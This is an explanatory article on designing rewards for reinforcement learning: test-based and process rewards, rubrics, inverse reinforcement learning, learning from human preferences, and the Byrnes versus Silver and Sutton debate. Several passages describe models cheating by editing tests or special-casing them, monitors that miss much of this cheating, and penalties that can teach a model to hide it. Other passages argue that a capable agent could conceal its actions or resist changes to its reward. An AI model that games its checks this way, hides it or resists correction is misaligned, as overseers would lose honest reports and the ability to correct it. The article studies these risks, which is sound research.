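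Testing the output of ordinary code can come fairly close to a full check if correct output is all that matters. If a program is wrong on 1% of inputs, a hundred random tests miss the error 37% of the time, and five hundred miss it only 0.7% of the time. However, somebody has to supply the right answer for each test, and even a large number of these tests wouldn't show whether the code is secure or whether another programmer could maintain it.

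The model also must not be able to tamper with the tests or tailor its program to them. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero, but the models then solved fewer of the original tasks, presumably because tests also help an honest programmer find mistakes. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored performance on the original tasks. This worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but other models could still write code that treated the tests as special cases.

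A second model can also read the transcript and look for cheating. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, such monitors caught 86–89% of cheating on short problems but only 42–65% in large codebases. METR's monitor also raised many false alarms, so METR staff reviewed the flagged runs by hand. A reward that relied on the monitor alone would penalize legitimate solutions that looked odd.

Suppose passing the tests earns 1 point, and a model passes in 30% of attempts when it works honestly but always passes when it cheats. If a monitor catches 65% of the cheating and cancels the reward, cheating still earns 0.35 on average, compared with 0.30 for honest work. Subtracting a further point for each detected case lowers the average for cheating to $0.35 - 0.65 = -0.30$, so honest work earns more. But a subtler form of cheating that the monitor catches only 20% of the time earns $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$,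 twice as much as honest work. METR warns that penalising detected cheating may therefore teach models to hide it, and cites early experiments in which this happened.

METR suggests using the monitor to find the weakness in the scoring code, then fixing it without penalising the model. The fix stops both subtle and obvious cheating that relies on that weakness, but someone has to recognise each new exploit. METR notes that telling a clever optimisation from a hack often takes specific domain knowledge, even when a program can score the task automatically.

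## Does it help to score the steps as well?

A process reward could penalise the model for simplifying 16/64 by crossing out the sixes, as long as somebody or something can identify the step as wrong. Experts usually can, but they can't read millions of solutions during training, so researchers train a second model to score the steps.

### Building a process reward model

A process reward model takes a question and a partial solution and estimates the probability that the latest step is correct. An outcome reward model takes a whole solution and estimates the probability that the final answer is correct.

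To build a process reward model, researchers have a language model write many solutions with one step per line, and then label the steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked people to mark the first major mistake in each solution. A step was a major mistake if it was false, or if the model would have to undo it to reach the right answer. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and every step after it counted as incorrect.

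Labelling steps by hand is slow, and harder subjects need experts. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a common substitute, in which a model finishes the solution several times from each step and the label depends on how many of these continuations reach the right answer. A person still has to supply that answer but doesn't have to read the steps. The experiments in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) used 15 solutions per question and 8 continuations per step. If each solution has ten steps, that is 1,200 continuations per question.

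The trained model's scores can serve as rewards, help to choose among finished answers, or guide corrections. In *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026), a language model rewrites its solution starting from the lowest-scoring step.

### Two errors that cancel

Suppose a model is asked how many eggs a cook has after buying 4 boxes of 6, dropping 3 eggs and then being given 5 more. The right answer is 26. The model writes the four steps below, and the last column gives made-up but plausible results for eight continuations from each step.

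| Step | Correct so far? | Continuations that reach 26 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 6 = 24 | Yes | 8 of 8 |
| 24 − 3 = 20 | No | 1 of 8 |
| 20 + 5 = 26 | No | 8 of 8 |
| The cook has 26 eggs | No | 8 of 8 |

An outcome reward gives this solution 1 despite both mistakes. A person marks the second step as the first mistake.

The continuations also show that the second step is wrong, because a model that adds correctly from 20 gets 25. But the third step, which is just as wrong, gets full marks because it brings the total back to 26. The continuations estimate a value function, which is the model's chance of success from a given point. A correct step can therefore get a bad label too, because all eight continuations from it may fail on a hard problem.

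Whole solutions can be compared by combining each one's step scores into a single number, for example by multiplying them. If a process reward model gives the steps of a four-step solution probabilities of 0.98, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.90, the solution scores about 0.004. A four-step solution with 0.95 for every step scores 0.81.

### What the early experiments found

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tested both kinds of feedback on arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, with a 70-billion-parameter model. They counted wrong final answers and had people look for faulty steps in solutions with correct final answers.

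| Training | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating people's worked solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with an outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with a process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two models answered by majority vote over 96 attempts, while the other two used their reward models to help choose an answer. In one faulty solution, a model calculating how many face masks a man uses in two days wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" but still got the correct answer, 12.

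The paper's best-known finding, that the two approaches give similar answers but different rates of faulty reasoning, comes from the first two rows. However, the process-based method in that comparison was imitation, and nobody scored any steps. The last two rows compare the two kinds of reward model directly and show practically no difference between them.

The outcome reward model may have done so well because it had learned to judge steps. Its predictions matched people's step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where bad steps more often help produce a good result.

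The rates of faulty reasoning are also rough, because each comes from 200 solutions and the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% rate would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a fault and 31.7% if one were enough.

Six months later, a much larger experiment at OpenAI favoured step labels. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to competition mathematics problems. Each labeller first had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of a set of test questions. The researchers mostly picked solutions that their current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the model had to be wrong about at least one step. They later estimated that this selection method makes labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

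For each of 500 test problems, a model based on GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions and each reward model picked one. The process reward model picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than taking the most common answer. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the process reward model got 72.9% right, the outcome reward model got 63.8%, and taking the most common answer got 61.3%.

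The two reward models had trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. The large process reward model replaced the human labellers, and every small reward model trained on the same solutions. Training on step labels gave better results than training on outcome labels at every amount of data. The step labels stopped at the first mistake, so the only extra information they gave was where that mistake was. This information matters most on hard problems, where nearly every attempt fails and learning that another one has failed is of little use.

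Step scores can also miss errors that an answer key would catch. In one probability problem, the process reward model accepted a solution that missed half of the favourable cases and gave the answer as 1/6 instead of 1/3.

Lightman and colleagues used the scores only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Their results are therefore good evidence that step scores help in choosing answers, but only indirect evidence that they help as rewards.

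### DeepSeek drops step scores

In January 2025 the company DeepSeek trained a strong reasoning model, R1-Zero, without scoring its reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the model earned reward for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. During training, its score on AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek's researchers had tried process reward models and gave three reasons for dropping them:

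- It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and labelling by hand doesn't scale.
- A model trained against a learned scorer ends up exploiting its flaws, and retraining the scorer adds cost and complexity.

They still found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, which fits Lightman and colleagues' results. In large-scale training, they judged the benefit too small to justify the extra computation. They published no figures for this comparison and say their failure does not prove the method can't work.

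R1-Zero also started from a capable model. DeepSeek used groups of 16 attempts per question, and if a model gets a question right 15.6% of the time, all 16 attempts fail only about 7% of the time. Early experiments with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME.

### When are outcomes enough in theory?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that outcome data can be nearly as informative as step data. They assume a fixed set of $n$ recorded runs, each with $H$ steps and labelled only with its total reward $R$. The learner looks for a reward for each step that makes the totals come out right:

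$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r} \sum_{\text{runs}} \left(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h) - R\right)^2$$

Suppose every run has a choice between a and b, then a choice between c and d, and each choice earns a reward between 0 and 1. In three recorded runs, a then c earned a total of 1, a then d earned 0, and b then c earned 2. The only step rewards that fit are 0 for a and d and 1 for b and c. The learner can therefore predict that b then d would earn 1, although no recorded run includes that sequence.

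Apart from a logarithmic term, the error in predicting a new policy's return is at most proportional to $H^{3/2}\sqrt{C/n}$. Here $C$, which measures coverage, is the largest factor by which the new policy takes any action in any state more often than the recorded runs did. The theorem also requires that the total is the sum of the step rewards and that the true reward function is among the candidates the learner considers.

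Coverage is a problem for language models because their state is usually all the text so far. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage then means covering whole runs. For example, the recorded runs might each consist of 20 yes-or-no choices made at random. If the state is just the number of choices made so far, a policy with fixed answers takes each of its actions twice as often as the recorded runs did, so $C = 2$. If the state includes every earlier choice, $C$ is about a million, because only about one recorded run in a million matches all of the policy's choices.

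Many tasks also break the assumption about sums. A proof is valid only if every step is, so its outcome behaves like a product. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) shows that when rewards do add up, using only totals adds a factor of $H$ that no algorithm can avoid. When success requires every step to succeed, a learner may need on the order of $2^H$ runs. Similarly, someone opening a lock with 20 two-way switches faces about a million combinations if they learn only whether the lock has opened, but can set the switches one at a time if each has an indicator light.

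For agents that collect their own data, the benefit of scoring steps also depends on the problem. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes under certain conditions, but also describes two-step problems where learning from outcomes takes exponentially more attempts than learning from step rewards.

Scoring a few large parts of a run may be a good compromise. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) analyses pass-or-fail feedback on $m$ equal segments of a run. The bound on the reward lost during learning contains the factor $e^{H r_{\max}/2m}$, where $H$ is the number of steps in a run and $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for a step. For 20 steps and a maximum reward of 1, this factor is about 22,000 with one segment and 12 with four.

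These are worst cases for learners that know little at the start. A language model that already solves some of the problems is in a much better position, which may be why DeepSeek could do without step scores.

### Which step scores are safe to train on?

Jia and colleagues also examined rewards based on sampled continuations. Let $V(s)$ be the chance of reaching the right answer from state $s$. They proved that rewarding each step with the chance of success after it can lead to a bad policy. For example, a model at a promising point could collect more reward by restating what it has already written. Their remedy is to reward the change, which for text is

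$$V(s') - V(s)$$

where $s'$ is the state after the step. This is the potential form without discounting, so it leaves the best policy unchanged.

Like the outcome reward, it also can't distinguish sound reasoning from errors that cancel. In the egg problem, suppose all eight continuations from the question alone reach 26. The four steps then receive 0, −7/8, +7/8 and 0. The second mistake regains what the first one lost, so the total is 0, the same as for a faultless solution. Rewards of this kind can speed up learning, but rewarding sound reasoning more than cancelling errors requires labels for the steps themselves, and usually someone who understands the steps to label them.

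### Scoring a whole proof

When the result is a proof, judging it means judging the reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one model to grade proofs written in ordinary language and another to write them. Mathematicians graded the first proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors, and 0 for fatally flawed. The grading model's reward was $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s'$ is the model's grade and $s$ is the mathematicians' grade.

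The grading model could still earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right grade and justifying it with faults that did not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the criticisms too, trained a third model on those ratings, and multiplied the reward by its score. The third model's average rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

The proof-writing model also has to grade its own proof. Its reward is 0.76 times the proof's grade plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. If a proof deserves 0, the model receives a reward of 0.24 when its self-assessment gives the proof 0 and properly explains the fault, and no reward when it rates the proof as perfect.

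In the last two rounds of training, automatic grading replaced the human graders. The program ran many checks on each proof and accepted a fault only if further checks confirmed it. If each check had an independent 10% chance of finding a certain flaw, 64 checks would all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But checks by the same model aren't independent, and may all miss the same mistake. Human experts who graded the final results found that the system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

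Formal proofs don't need a learned grader. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) gives a short example, a proof that A implies that B implies A. Line 1 assumes A, line 2 assumes B, line 3 repeats A from line 1, and line 4 concludes that B implies A. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every line follows from the lines and rules it cites, so a second error can't make up for the first.

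AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, learned by reinforcement learning to write proofs that the Lean checker accepts. The reward is still sparse, because one bad line makes the whole proof fail. Lean can check whether the first 20 lines are valid, but not whether they lead towards the theorem.

### Rubrics for work that no program can check

Most subjects have no proof checker, but a language model can instead score each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria. A rubric usually covers qualities of the finished work rather than its steps, but like step scoring, it gives more detail than a single pass or fail.

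*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at the investment company Vanguard used a rubric to train a model that rewrites questions for a search system. Subject experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers condensed the explanations into four weighted criteria: keeping the user's intent, keeping names and numbers, being specific, and being well formed. A language model scored each criterion 0, 1 or 2, and the reward combined the weighted scores with a measure of how well the search had worked.

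With a pass-or-fail reward, only 6.5% of groups contained attempts that earned different rewards, so the model learned nothing from the rest. With the combined reward, this share rose to 44%. The share of questions with an answer among the top three results was up to 6% higher than with sparse rewards. This gain is modest, but it required only about 100 examples from experts. The experiments used general questions, so they do not show how much the method helps with financial ones.

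A rubric that never changes is also easy to exploit. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, trained a small model to write fiction against a fixed rubric. The reward kept rising, but within a few hundred steps the model's win rate against its original version stopped improving, at around 55–65%. They then introduced criteria one at a time, every 100 steps. The newest criterion always carried half the weight, so with five criteria, the other four counted for an eighth each. A frozen copy of the original model compared pairs of stories on each criterion.

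This version kept improving for over 1,000 steps, and human judges preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. The method also raised scores by 14.6% on HealthBench, a set of health conversations. The training needed no human labels, but physicians had to write the criteria that defined a good answer in HealthBench.

### Should people have to understand every step?

Some researchers favour supervising the process for safety reasons. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, of the research organisation Ought, argued for this in the 2022 post *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes*. One worry is that a system trained only on results may adopt strategies that people can't follow. Lightman and colleagues add that step feedback directly rewards reasoning that people endorse.

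Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction. It could learn to steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action on its own merits, an action earns no extra reward if it later changes their preferences.

*MONA* (2025) turns this idea into a training method. The agent maximises only the reward for its current step, as if the discount factor were 0. To make it plan ahead, an overseer adds a second reward for how useful the step seems for the future:

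$$r_t = r_t^{\text{immediate}} + r_t^{\text{approval}}$$

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and earns a reward of 1 if the program passes. The program passes 40% of the time with thorough tests and always passes with trivial ones. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to write trivial tests, because they earn an average reward of 1 instead of 0.4. Under *MONA*, the reward for passing doesn't affect how the agent learns to write tests. If the overseer gives thorough tests 0.8 and trivial ones 0.2, the agent learns to write thorough tests.

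The method doesn't help if the overseer mistakes bad tests for good ones. The paper presents this as a tradeoff, in which single-step hacks remain possible but are easier to deal with than multi-step plans.

The overseer's approval has to reflect progress, so the method needs expertise that outcome rewards don't require. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of computer chips. A program can measure a chip's area and power consumption, but judging each step of the layout takes detailed knowledge of chip design. On a Rubik's Cube, an overseer who knows only the layer-by-layer method would approve that method's turns and reject most of DeepCubeA's much shorter solutions. DeepSeek's researchers left R1-Zero's reasoning unsupervised partly because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what it could discover.

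That freedom made the reasoning harder to read, because R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in the same solution. For the next model, R1, the researchers added a reward for keeping to one language. This made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance, whereas Lightman and colleagues had hoped that process supervision would improve both performance and safety, so that developers would have no reason to avoid it.

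Agents can game step scores too. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies trained directly on a process reward model can exploit its systematic errors without reasoning any better. If the reward is the sum of the step scores, a model can increase its reward by adding trivial, correct steps. Multiplying the scores favours short solutions, because ten steps scored 0.98 each give a reward of 0.82, while thirty give 0.55.

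Step scores also apply only to what the model writes. Uesato and colleagues caution that the written steps may not match the computation that produced the answer, particularly where a model has a reason to deceive.

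## Can people show or judge what they cannot describe?

Labelling steps and writing rubrics both depend on someone who can say what makes a step or an answer good. But people have many skills they can't explain. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick a friend's face out of a crowd, but they couldn't write instructions that would let a stranger do it.

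Riding a bicycle is another of Polanyi's examples. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side. For the same lean, the turn has to be four times as wide at twice the speed. Cyclists get this right without having heard of the rule, and memorising it wouldn't teach anyone to ride.

Someone with this kind of knowledge can still pass it on to a learning program by demonstrating the task or judging the program's attempts.

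### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain someone's recorded behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gives three algorithms for this and identifies the main difficulty, which is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

Suppose an expert walks straight from square 1 to square 5 of the corridor. A reward of 1 for entering square 5 explains this, as does a reward of 2, or a reward of −1 for every step until the end. Even a reward of zero everywhere fits because, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, every policy is optimal under it.

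Some of these differences are harmless, since doubling a reward or adding potentials never changes the best policy. Others matter only when the environment changes. In the original corridor, an expert who wants to reach square 5 behaves identically to one who wants to reach the far end. If the corridor gained a sixth square, the first expert would still stop at square 5, while the second would carry on.

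Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward that gives the observed behaviour the largest advantage over the alternatives. With a reward of 1 for square 5 and a discount factor of 0.9, a single wrong step reduces the expert's discounted reward by 0.19 from square 4, 0.17 from square 3, 0.15 from square 2 and 0.07 from square 1, or about 0.59 in total. With a reward of zero everywhere, a wrong step makes no difference, so the method rules out that reward. It also needs a limit on the size of the rewards, because doubling them would double the total. This is a sensible way to choose, but the expert may have had a different reward in mind.

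More demonstrations of the same kind don't help, because even perfect information about the best behaviour leaves the reward undetermined, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note. They show that demonstrations in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, can resolve the ambiguity for agents that also earn a bonus for keeping their choices varied. The corridor with a sixth square is a useful second environment.

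The program also needs a model of how the expert chooses actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out how far a person can depart from the standard models before the program infers the wrong goal. Someone who solves a Rubik's Cube by the beginner's method might take 100 turns to solve a cube that can be solved in 20. A program that assumed they were taking the shortest route to their goal would infer that they wanted something other than a solved cube, such as a finished cross on the bottom face.

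An agent can sometimes do as well as the expert without finding the expert's reward. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered tasks such as driving, where it is hard to write down how to trade one aim off against another. They assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum $w^\top\phi(s)$ of known features, such as speed and distance to the next car. The return of a policy $\pi$ is then

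$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w^\top\phi(s_t)\right] = w^\top\mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right]$$

If the agent's feature totals $\mu(\pi)$ match the expert's, their returns are equal for every weight vector $w$, including the one the expert has in mind. The expert therefore doesn't have to state the weights, but someone still has to list the features.

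### Teaching a helicopter to do flips

A good pilot can fly a model helicopter through a flip but would struggle to express the manoeuvre as a reward. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) used a reward with 24 features, including errors in position and orientation and sudden changes in the controls. They recorded a pilot's flight and used inverse reinforcement learning to find the feature weights, but the intermediate weights often led to controllers that were unsafe to fly.

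The researchers therefore set the weights by hand, using the pilot's flying as a guide. They took about an hour to find weights for the flip that worked in simulation. The real helicopter then wobbled, which it didn't do when the pilot flew it, so they increased the penalty for sudden changes in the controls. They could see the problem by comparing the two flights, but they had to know which weight would fix it.

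The helicopter also learned the funnel, in which it tilts steeply and flies sideways around a circle with its nose or tail pointing at the centre. With the tail pointing inwards, it kept its position to within about 1.5 metres over twelve circuits, whereas expert pilots can hold that accuracy for one or two.

Setting the weights wasn't enough for the tic-toc, in which the helicopter points its tail at the ground and swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum. The reward penalises departures from a target path, and the researchers repeatedly failed to write down a path that the helicopter could fly. They obtained one from the pilot's flights instead (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010, *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*). The pilot flew each manoeuvre about ten times, and the program used the best five or so.

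The program treats each flight as an imperfect copy of one intended path, flown at varying speed. It lines the flights up in time and estimates the path they share, taking account of how the helicopter can move. Averaging the flights moment by moment would not have worked. If the helicopter is tipped 40 degrees forward in one flight and 40 degrees back in another at the same moment, the tilts cancel out and the average loses the swing.

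The helicopter flew the resulting tic-toc on the first attempt. A fairly wide range of weights worked well with target paths obtained this way, probably because the helicopter could fly them almost exactly. The pilot agreed that it flew better than he had in the demonstrations. The program could filter out many of his mistakes because they differed from one flight to the next, but it could not have removed a mistake that he made every time.

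A target path specifies much less than a full reward function, because it gives little guidance in states far from the path. Obtaining one also normally requires someone who can fly the manoeuvre. In "chaos", one of the hardest manoeuvres, the helicopter flips over and over while spinning at more than 300 degrees per second. The researchers achieved this without a demonstration by using the pilot's ordinary flips and redesigning the controller to handle the spin separately. This took a detailed understanding of how helicopters move.

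### Choosing between two clips

Some tasks are beyond any demonstrator. A person may have no practical way to control a robot that has many joints and a body unlike a human one, yet may know at once whether it is moving well. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built a reward out of such judgements. Their system does three things at the same time:

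- The agent practises, using the current estimate of the reward.
- A person watches pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip in each pair.
- A neural network adjusts the estimated reward to fit all the choices so far.

If $\hat r$ is the estimated reward for a step, the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\sum \hat r_1}}{e^{\sum \hat r_1} + e^{\sum \hat r_2}}$$

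where each sum runs over the steps of one clip. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which works much like the Elo ratings of chess players. If the rewards add up to 2 in clip 1 and to 1 in clip 2, the probability is $e^2/(e^2 + e) \approx 0.73$. If the person picks clip 2, training raises the estimated reward for steps like those in clip 2 and lowers it for steps like those in clip 1.

Christiano and colleagues also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which limits the effect of a careless answer. Without this assumption, when the two clips' totals differ by 10, the formula gives the worse clip only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being chosen, so the network would have to change a great deal to account for one mistake. With the assumption, the chance is about 1 in 20.

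In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) adds that the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours in that time. OpenAI researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip by hand, but it produced a much less elegant backflip. However, the researchers made the 900 comparisons themselves.

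Contractors who knew nothing about the method provided most of the judgements in the other experiments. On a set of standard robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Sometimes the judgements led to better results, as in the racing game *Enduro*, where an agent trained on them did better than one trained on the game's score. Overtaking another car earns points, but an agent exploring at random seldom manages it. The judges preferred clips in which the agent was catching up, so they were shaping the reward without being asked to.

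People have to keep judging as the agent improves. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the comparisons covered only clips of an unskilled agent, and the network learned only part of the true reward. In *Pong*, a simple tennis game, one agent trained on such a reward learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played extremely long rallies.

Demonstrations and comparisons can also work together. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, used both to train agents on nine video games without using the games' scores. Their agents beat agents that only imitated the demonstrations in seven games, and played better than people in two. The researchers still found cases of reward hacking, in which the agent exploited errors in the learned reward.

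### What the judge has to see

A judge can only reward a difference that is visible in the clip. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera. The judges rewarded this because it looked like a grasp from that angle. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture to help the judges estimate depth.

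People can't judge a quantity from video if the video doesn't show it. The standard versions of the robot tasks that Christiano and colleagues used penalise large torques, the twisting forces at the joints, but the researchers removed those penalties because a person watching a clip can't see torque. A designer who cared about torque would have to display it on the screen or write that part of the reward by hand.

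The clip also has to be long enough for the judge to follow what is happening. In the robot tasks, comparing single frames was far less useful than comparing clips. In the video game *Q\*bert*, the agent trained on human judgements never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

Finally, the judge has to know which clip is better. OpenAI acknowledges that the method is only as good as the judge's intuition about what looks right. A backflip suits the method because progress is easy to see. A robot that gets halfway round and lands on its head is plainly closer to a backflip than one that only hops.

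### Comparing scrambled cubes

A novice who watches two clips of someone turning a scrambled Rubik's Cube has no such intuition. If they say they can't compare the clips, Christiano and colleagues' system discards the pair. If they call the clips equally good, the system records a preference of one half for each, which pushes the two estimated rewards together. After enough such answers, every scrambled cube has about the same estimated reward, and the reward is sparse again.

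A novice who guesses will probably pick the neater cube. They would presumably prefer the cube with three corners out of place to the one with a single face turned, although the second is much closer to solved. The network would then learn something like the sticker count, and it would have the same faults.

The novice can judge reliably only when one of the clips shows a solved cube. An agent that starts by turning faces at random will almost never produce such a clip, and a simple program can recognise a solved cube without the novice.

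An experienced solver could do better by judging which cube is further along in the method they know. The learned reward would then have the faults of CubeBench's stage score, including low ratings for most cubes one turn from solved. A demonstration of the method has a similar limitation, though it can teach an agent to solve the cube that way. Someone who doesn't know any method would gain little from either approach beyond what a check for the solved state provides.

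### Rewards from measurements and user feedback

Progress is easier to measure for goals such as getting fitter or learning a language. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose basing rewards on such measurements for agents that act in the real world for months or years. They object to training these agents on an expert's opinion of each action. They argue that an expert who judges an action before seeing its consequences can't reward a strategy that is better than the expert realizes. To judge a cake recipe, for example, they would rather ask someone how the cake tasted than have an expert rate the recipe.

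In their sketch, a neural network chooses and combines measurements to suit the user's goal. For "improve my fitness" it might use heart rate, hours of sleep and number of steps. For "help me learn Spanish" it might use exam results. The user then reports how satisfied they are, and the network adjusts the reward. If $\theta$ stands for the network's settings and $U$ for the user's satisfaction, the aim is

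$$\max_\theta\; U(\pi_\theta), \quad \text{where } \pi_\theta \text{ is the best policy under the reward } r_\theta$$

This has the same structure as Singh and colleagues' search for the best reward, with the user's satisfaction as the task metric.

Suppose the reward for a day is the number of steps in thousands plus $\theta$ times the hours of sleep, and $\theta$ starts at 1. A day with 20,000 steps and 5 hours of sleep scores 25, and a day with 10,000 steps and 8 hours of sleep scores 18. The agent pushes the user towards days like the first, and the user notices being tired and complains. Raising $\theta$ to 4 changes the scores to 40 and 42, so the agent now favours the more restful day, without the user having to work out how much sleep should count.

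Silver and Sutton expect this kind of correction to make agents safer. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an agent that maximises paperclip production. Signs of human concern could change the agent's reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set for one another, but concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also accept that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods.

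### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to give AI systems safe motivations, replied in 2025 that the proposal leaves the central problem unsolved. If every available combination of measurements leads to dangerous behaviour in a powerful agent, a clever way of choosing among them doesn't help. Byrnes imagines an agent that threatens its user into exercising. In the fitness example, an agent could also raise the score by shaking the step counter, and changing $\theta$ would not stop it.

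Silver and Sutton could answer that the user would object and the network would adjust. Byrnes agrees that this kind of repair works on today's agents and will keep working for a while. For example, the white lines exposed the robot's false grasp. But Byrnes expects such repairs to fail once an agent can plan well enough to foresee the correction, because it could then treat the correction as another obstacle and hide what it is doing.

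*We need a field of Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) uses a penalty for lying to illustrate the difficulty. The penalty sounds like a good idea, but the agent loses reward only when somebody detects the lie, so in practice it is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, which sounds like a bad idea. User satisfaction has this weakness too, since it depends on what the user knows.

Byrnes's other main concern is that agents often choose plans by their learned value function, which may disagree with the reward in situations they haven't encountered. People do something similar when they refuse to try an addictive drug because they don't want to come to crave it, even though taking it would be rewarding. An agent might resist a change to its reward for the same kind of reason, and it might act before training could correct this.

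The disagreement is about whether people can keep correcting an agent as it becomes more capable, and neither side offers an experiment. The repaired grasp supports Silver and Sutton, but only for a weak agent. Byrnes gets some support from METR's warning that penalising detected cheating can teach models to hide it, though hiding a shortcut in a coding task is very different from resisting correction over months. His argument is also mainly about future agents that learn almost everything by reinforcement learning, and he thinks current language models get most of their behaviour from human text.

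Byrnes believes that a safe reward function probably exists. The companion essay *Reward Function Design* cites human social instincts as evidence, on the view that the brain has its own reward function, which sometimes produces compassion. Nobody knows in enough detail how it does this, so Byrnes wants reward design to become its own research field. Byrnes complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically spends only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be. One reader replied that the same gap exists for language models, where reinforcement learning has a growing role and another language model often turns written principles into the reward.

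## Can language models write the reward function?

Language models already do much of the reward design in robotics. They write the reward as a short program and improve it through trial and error, much as human experts do.

### One round of the loop

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* divides the process into five stages:

1. A language model reads a description of the task, and often the simulator's code, and writes several reward functions.
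2. A program checks that each one runs. Some methods also check that it scores recorded successes above recorded failures.
3. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each reward that passes.
4. A success score, a person or another model judges the trained policies.
5. The program selects the best reward and returns it to the language model with the results. The model revises it, and the next round begins.

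In one run, a simulated robot arm had to press a button. The model wrote eight rewards, all of which passed the checks, and each was used to train a policy for a million steps. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never succeeded. The program kept the best reward and showed the model how the value of each term in that reward, such as those for reaching and pressing, had changed during training. The model then revised it.

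All eight rewards came from the same model and the same description, so a designer who asked for only one could easily have got a useless one. But each reward was used to train only one policy, so some of the difference between their results may be due to chance in training.

### Eureka and the experts

That run used the method from *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), the starting point for most later work. A month earlier, *Self-Refined Large Language Model as Automated Reward Function Designer* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) had proposed a similar approach for robots.

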